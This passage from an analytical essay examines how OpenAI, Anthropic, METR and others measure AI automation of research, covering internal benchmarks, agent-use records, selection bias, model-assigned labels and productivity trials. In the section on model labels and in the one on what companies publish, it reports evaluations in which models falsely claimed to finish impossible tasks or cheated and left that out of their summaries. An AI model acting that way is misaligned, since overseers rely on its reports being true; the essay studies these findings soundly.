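A third internal test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, hardly better than GPT-5.4's. GPT-6 Astra later reached 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI still puts this below its guideline for a "High" level of AI self-improvement, which it defines as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer.

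GPT-5.5 thus solved about half of one set of OpenAI's internal problems and almost none of another. Both sets require finding the cause of a failure in the company's own code and experiments. The problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A were probably harder, since they had delayed major projects, and some were impossible. Selection filters still affect results when tasks come from inside a lab, and here the choice of filter seems to have affected scores more than the choice of model.

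The debugging test also includes only bugs that somebody found. An error like the one in the attention example, where copies on different GPUs slowly drift apart, can't become a task if nobody notices it. OpenAI partly addresses this with six tasks in which the model has to rediscover either misbehaviour by an AI system or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for.

OpenAI tested Astra with four other tests that it had introduced with GPT-5.6. In one, the agent writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. Public training data probably contains little about that hardware, so the test covers some of the secret work that public benchmarks can't cover.

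The other three are closer to those benchmarks. They are a shortened PostTrainBench, a task that involves training a small language model on one H100, and a revised MLE-bench with 72 problems, some from 2025 and 2026. The revised MLE-bench compares each solution with a set of strong AI-written ones instead of awarding medals, so its scores can't be compared directly with earlier MLE-bench scores. OpenAI notes that success on the small language model task doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and operate frontier-scale training runs.

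### What OpenAI's researchers gave to agents

Tests made from past work can't show how researchers use agents now. For its report of September 6, 2026, OpenAI examined records of its staff's agent use. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human time.

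OpenAI used the phases in Epoch AI's taxonomy to sort the tokens that agents produced. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. All categories had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring runs. Public benchmarks contain few tasks of that kind. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

Token counts are a poor measure of importance. An agent might produce two million tokens while tracing a bug and two thousand while recommending that the company abandon a project, so planning's small share of tokens doesn't show that agents had little influence on plans. But OpenAI also states that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Short planning outputs therefore probably don't fully explain the small share.

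The token shares also can't replace the weights w in the earlier formula, because those weights cover all the work at the lab. If researchers never asked an agent to allocate computing power, that work would use no tokens, however much time people spent on it.

OpenAI then used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded. It grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once.

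This puts a limit on what the agents achieved alone. If S is the success rate for tasks of a given length and v is the share of successes that involved an intervention, the rate of unaided success is

u = S(1 − v).

Because v is above one half, the unaided success rate u would be below 50% even if every task had succeeded. Under this count, u can't be 80% for an agent on tasks of four to eight hours.

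Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), concluded from OpenAI's figures that progress was much slower than the company's summary suggests. On his reading, the length of task that agents completed without help 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes. The two accounts are compatible, because success with help can improve while unaided success doesn't, and success on long tasks can rise from 20% to 50% without changing the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time.

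Counting every intervention as a failure is also strict, because a researcher may step in to save time or change the goal when the agent would have finished the original task. Naam's figure is therefore better read as a cautious estimate of what agents did alone than as a limit on what they could do.

OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for human direction, so the frequent interventions are consistent with the claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the result to a layer that carries out work around human researchers. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research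 questions and need less supervision.

Some of the best evidence in OpenAI's report is a decline in how often people ask colleagues for technical help. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't move to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. These changes don't depend on a model's judgement of success, but they cover only troubleshooting, and OpenAI describes part of this evidence as anecdotal.

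The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had grown considerably since 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

### Anthropic's index and training-code task

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures a share of work instead of a success rate. The company's models rate records of its research and development on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to level 4, at which people still supervise.

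The share of work rated above a threshold can grow very quickly while the typical rating changes more gradually. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If 1% of the work is at level 4 or above, the average rating is about 2.4. If 26% is, the average is about 3.5. A 26-fold increase in the index would then reflect a rise of little more than one point in the average. That would still be a large change in six months, but the average gives a better idea of its size.

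The February figure is also a partial check on the model that assigns the ratings. If the model often mistook ordinary assistance for leadership, the February share could not have been under 1%. This check works only if Anthropic rated both months the same way. The records may also have changed, because agents that write more of the notes and messages can make their own role look larger.

Anthropic's other measure tests how much faster Claude can make training code run. The speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A timer can measure this result, so it depends much less on judgement than the index does.

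The significance of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. In OpenAI's small language-model task, the score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, a speed-up of 3.6 times, while a speed-up of 52 times would score 98%. Production training code that many engineers have tuned for years is unlikely to leave so much room for improvement.

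Faster code also doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If running the code took up 30% of a project, making it 3 times faster would shorten the project by 20%, and making it 52 times faster would shorten it by 29%. The other 70% of the original time would go on work that the test doesn't measure.

### Which tasks enter the records

Researchers are more likely to give an agent a task if they expect the agent to succeed. OpenAI then counts only the tasks whose outcomes it can establish, and routine work is more likely to have a clear outcome. The numbers in this example are invented.

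| Kind of task | All tasks | Given to an agent | With a clear outcome | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 50 | 45 | 0.8 |
| Difficult | 40 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 |

The agent would succeed at 56% of all the tasks, but it succeeds at 70% of those it receives, and the company records a success rate of 75%. The same kind of error arises when companies publish their easier projects more often, except that in this case researchers first choose which tasks to delegate.

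The recorded success rate can also fall when the agent hasn't changed. If researchers grow more confident and hand over 25 difficult tasks instead of 10, and the same share of them have clear outcomes, the recorded rate falls from 75% to 69%. OpenAI reports that its researchers began delegating higher-level and longer tasks during 2026. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this effect, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

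This weakens Naam's conclusion as well as OpenAI's. A flat 80% horizon could mean that agents didn't improve, or that researchers gave them harder work as the agents improved. Rising success rates could come from better agents, or from researchers who had learned which tasks to delegate and when to step in. A company could separate these explanations by rerunning a fixed set of past tasks with each new model, as OpenAI does with its debugging test.

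In its records, OpenAI also counts every member of the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and those who build infrastructure. Part of the summer was unusual because teams were reorganising their work to meet new security restrictions on training.

### Labels assigned by models

The companies use models to label this work because there is too much of it for people to read. A model's labelling errors can matter more than its overall accuracy suggests, especially for rare kinds of task. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of 1,000 short tasks and 30% of 50 long ones. If the model labels 5% of the short tasks as long and makes no other mistakes, 100 tasks will be labelled long, and half of them will be short. The success rate on long tasks will appear to be 60%, twice the true rate.

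Agents can also give misleading accounts of their own work. OpenAI reports that in tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The UK AI Security Institute found that when GPT-5.6 Sol was given machine learning tasks with impossibly high targets, it often failed to mention in its summary that it had cheated. Both sets of tasks put unusual pressure on the agent, so the results don't show how often this happens in everyday work. But a model that judged success mainly from an agent's final message would count some failures as successes.

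OpenAI says it looks for a "ground truth" outcome, which should catch many of these cases. It describes its methods as preliminary and hasn't published a comparison of the model's labels with those of the researchers who requested the work. Such a comparison would take little work. If researchers checked 200 randomly chosen labels and found 10% wrong, the standard error of that figure would be only about 2 percentage points.

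### What the companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which internal measurements to release and when to stop releasing them. OpenAI withdrew OpenAI-Proof Q&A after its newest model scored close to zero. Its reason is plausible, and it had published unflattering scores over several releases, although a sceptic might find the timing convenient. It withdrew Monorepo-Bench at the same time because models were doing too well.

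The companies have mixed incentives. High scores may attract customers and investors, but low scores help OpenAI show that a model hasn't reached the High level, at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards. thezvi considers that threshold "ludicrously high" but agrees that GPT-5.5 didn't meet it. OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better prompting or software might bring out more.

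Outsiders can't inspect the pull requests, the bugs or the 20 delayed projects. Anyone could examine the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, but only OpenAI could discover that some of its internal questions were impossible. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI's models have trained on the internal code and discussions that the tasks came from.

Independent evaluators have so far provided only a limited check. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks, but the model cheated so much that METR didn't consider the resulting time horizon reliable. According to OpenAI, METR relied on other test results and on incident reports shared by OpenAI to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

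An evaluator with access to the original records could draw a random sample of 200 items from Anthropic's work and have them rated by people who hadn't seen Claude's ratings. This would estimate the 26% share with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The sample would have to include work that nobody gave to an agent and projects without a clear result.

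## Whether public benchmark scores carry over to lab work

Some researchers treat public tasks as an adequate proxy for work inside AI companies, because models that improve on one kind of task usually improve on others too. Epoch AI has collected much of the evidence for this view, and METR's David Rein defends a cautious version of it. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, he argues that if the methods that improve models at software are general, developers may find it relatively easy to apply them elsewhere. He accepts that software scores may overestimate models' ability in areas developers have neglected. This problem matters less for frontier AI work, which developers have strong reasons to train for.

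In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) present their trial as some evidence that AI systems are less capable in practice than common benchmarks suggest.

Scores could also underestimate how well agents do in lab work, because a company can give its agents better tools, more context and denser metrics than outside evaluators can. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, comes closest to this position. He argues that coding agents have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce, though he doesn't compare this estimate with benchmark scores.

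### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks.

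The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's current count, to place models on a single scale. Its correlations with the benchmarks in the comparison ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of this agreement is automatic because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

Release dates also raise the correlations. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of general progress up to its release date, t, and a separate ability, e, that has no connection with the other benchmark. The correlation between the scores is then

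Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance. If release dates spread the scores 1.6 times as much as the separate abilities do, the correlation is 0.72, yet models released on the same day would show none. Epoch AI warns about this effect. METR's time-horizon data, for instance, run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models the same way.

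Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation in scores. One combination, which appears to reflect general capability, accounts for about half of the variation. A second accounts for much less and distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

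The article offers two explanations for the dominant combination. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many different tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but performance on work the benchmarks don't sample could differ. For example, a model that improved at mathematics and coding would also get better at operating large training runs in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would do so only if its developer had worked on that too.

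Public benchmarks are also limited in range. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies disagreed about how many underlying abilities language models have, and attributes this partly to benchmark collections that cover too little. Most benchmarks in these collections use self-contained tasks that a program can grade, so agreement among their scores is weak evidence about performance on work that isn't self-contained or that a program can't grade.

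Even if public benchmark scores correlated perfectly with success at lab work, they would not show how well models do at that work. In this invented example, the models rank in the same order on both versions of lab work as on the public benchmark.

| Model | Public benchmark | Lab work, if slightly harder | Lab work, if much harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | 1% |
| B | 40% | 35% | 4% |
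| C | 60% | 54% | 9% |
| D | 80% | 75% | 20% |

To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to test at least a few of the models on lab work. Rankings may not carry over perfectly either, since the maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches found a weakness in GPT-5 that had not shown up in its test scores.

### Messier tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, studied how complications found in real work affect success. Their main measure is the time horizon. They collected about 170 software and research tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and estimated the other times. They then ran agents on the tasks and fitted the curve

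p = σ(β (log h − log t)),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t the time a person needs and h the agent's horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns the result into a probability. When t equals h, p is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Kwa and colleagues then checked the longer tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, such as irreversible mistakes, a resource the agent has to ration, or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, each additional factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task had 3.2 factors, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

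If the same relationship held for tasks with nine factors, success would fall by another 47 points, and an agent that completed half of the average tasks would complete 3% of these. At 15 factors the predicted rate would be negative, so the relationship can't stay linear that far. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for current models, which probably exaggerates the effect. The result still suggests that success rates on clean tasks overstate success on messy ones.

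However, on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. A benchmark can therefore overstate how capable models are and still track their improvement well. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an easy sample of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

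### Newcomers and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories, splitting one issue in two to make six tasks. The maintainers graded each solution as they would a pull request. Outside contractors attempted four of the tasks and took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Three of the four took a maintainer five minutes each and the contractors 69 to 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes.

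The agents, which ran on models from 2024, did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. They failed all of about 30 attempts at one of the five-minute tasks, which was to add simple comments to ten files. The contractors often didn't know the tools used in the repository. The models could use the tools but had difficulty with the wider context of the code.

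METR usually measures horizons against people who are new to the code, so a long horizon may correspond to much less of a maintainer's time. The AXRP interview gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, that is 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's work.

That conversion is probably too severe for long tasks, because some of the time a newcomer spends learning a codebase is the same however long the task is. If that fixed time were 75 minutes, a newcomer would need 80 minutes for a task that takes a maintainer five, and 95 minutes for one that takes a maintainer 20, which is close to what the contractors needed. But a task that takes a maintainer four hours would take a newcomer only 1.3 times as long, and Opus 4.5's horizon would equal about three and a half hours of a maintainer's time. In a frontier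 company's codebase, the fixed time could be weeks. Four comparisons from one repository are too few to determine which conversion is right.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Mistaking a 3-minute task for a 30-minute one would therefore change the predicted chance of success very little, but mistaking a 30-minute task for a five-hour one would change it a great deal. Uncertainty about the newcomers' extra time thus matters most for the long tasks that companies would most like to delegate.

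The repository results also give a reason to think that public scores understate how well agents would do in lab work. If agents fail because they lack a maintainer's knowledge, a company could supply some of it through documentation, past discussions and records of experiments. Such records greatly improved Claude Opus 5's predictions of experimental results in the study described earlier.

### Developers in their own repositories

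Becker and colleagues tested AI tools on 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from repositories to which they had contributed for five years on average, and random assignment decided whether they could use AI on each one. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect was

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

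with an adjustment for how long the developers expected each task to take. They had forecast that AI would shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions, so they resemble production training code more than a Kaggle script does. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and said the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising their results to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

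An AI can score 30% on a benchmark and still slow developers down in practice. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. If the AI succeeds, the developer spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking. If it fails, the developer loses an hour and then does the task by hand, which takes 180 minutes in total. With a 30% success rate, the average time is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 180 = 132 minutes, or 10% longer than without AI. In this example, the AI saves time only if its success rate exceeds 37.5%.

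METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero.

Selection probably made these savings look too small. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If a developer had one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI made no difference, AI would save 47% of the total time. A trial that included only the other nine tasks would find no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which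 may have made this selection stronger.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is consistent with METR's concern that AI would have helped more on the tasks missing from the trial. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

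### Faster researchers and faster research

Survey respondents report larger gains. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in the first trial. An exploratory METR analysis of seven staff members' work with Claude Code found time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, but its author considers these estimates a soft upper limit on the real gain.

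Kwa used a measure of output instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If M is the increase in code and β the share of a researcher's time that coding used to take, a standard economic model gives an increase in output of

U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. This estimate assumes that the new code is as valuable per line as the old, but Kwa acknowledges that AI may write longer code or code that is not much needed. If AI used 1.83 times as many lines for the same functions, U would be between about 1.8 and 2.1 in a more detailed version of his model. Other METR staff disagree with his conclusions.

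This is evidence that agents are useful in a lab, but they could still do worse there than on public benchmarks. Of the usual reasons for expecting them to do better, better tools and richer context are plausible, since Kwa and colleagues spent only limited effort on adapting their agents and call their results a reasonable lower bound. Dense metrics are a weaker reason, because most public benchmarks already give the agent a clear goal that a program can score. Metrics help agents more in a lab only where the company's metrics are better than the benchmark's.

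In April 2026, in a passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic described the effect of AI on its overall pace of progress as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

These statements can be consistent with Kwa's estimate because research also needs computing power. He cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speedup is

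R = U^0.55 × C^0.45,

where C is the increase in compute. With compute unchanged, a U of 2.8 gives an R of about 1.8, and doubling the pace would require a U of about 3.5. A speedup of 1.8 isn't obviously "well short" of 2, but Kwa's figure for code covers the months after most of the work behind Anthropic's April statement.

The same overall speedup could come from agents of very different ability. If R is 1.5, U could be 2.1 with the exponent of 0.55, or 4 with an exponent of 0.29. A U of 2.1 might mean that the agents fail at much of the lab's work despite high benchmark scores, while a U of 4 might mean that they are as capable as their scores suggest but the company doesn't have enough GPUs to run its experiments without delay. Slow human review or reluctance to delegate would also limit the speedup.

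A high benchmark score doesn't imply any particular speedup, so a speedup below 2 can't refute the score. Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was mostly in engineering and not in research judgement. This fits the concern that benchmarks leave out decisions about research, although companies may have delegated engineering first.

Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its April estimate. It did give METR some unpublished results from its monitoring of research acceleration for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Other outsiders can't use those results to separate the possible causes.

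### Comparisons that would settle the question

A direct test would give the same agents public benchmark tasks and a random sample of a company's work, including work that researchers normally keep for themselves. Engineers would grade both sets by the same standard. The agents would attempt each set twice, once with public tools and once with the company's tools and records. The invented numbers below show what the results might look like.

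| Tasks | Public tools | Company tools and records |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 60% | 70% |
| Random sample of lab work | 30% | 50% |

If agents scored 60% on a public benchmark, switching to lab work lowered their success by 30 points, and the company's tools recovered 20, agents at the company would succeed at 50% of the work. The published score would be 10 points too high, and both Becker and colleagues' doubts about benchmarks and the argument about better tools would be correct. If the tools recovered 40 points instead, the published score would be 10 points too low.

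If a model scored 60% on one set of 200 tasks and 50% on another, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points. A company would need more tasks to measure a 10-point gap well, especially if many came from the same project. It would also need to choose the tasks at random, since OpenAI's hand-picked internal tests produced scores near both ends of the scale. Sorting the tasks by kind of work would show how much of the gap came from the mix of tasks and how much from harder tasks of the same kind. Testing several models would show whether the gap was consistent enough for outsiders to estimate success on lab work from new benchmark scores.

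Measuring the effect on research speed would take a different experiment. A company could randomly give some teams more access to agents and, independently, give some teams more GPUs. If the extra agent access helped much more on teams that also got extra GPUs, compute was probably limiting the work. If it helped little even on those teams, the more likely limits would be the agents' ability or the time people needed to check the agents' work. Giving teams extra access would also avoid a problem METR had in its second trial, because nobody would have to give up tools they already used.
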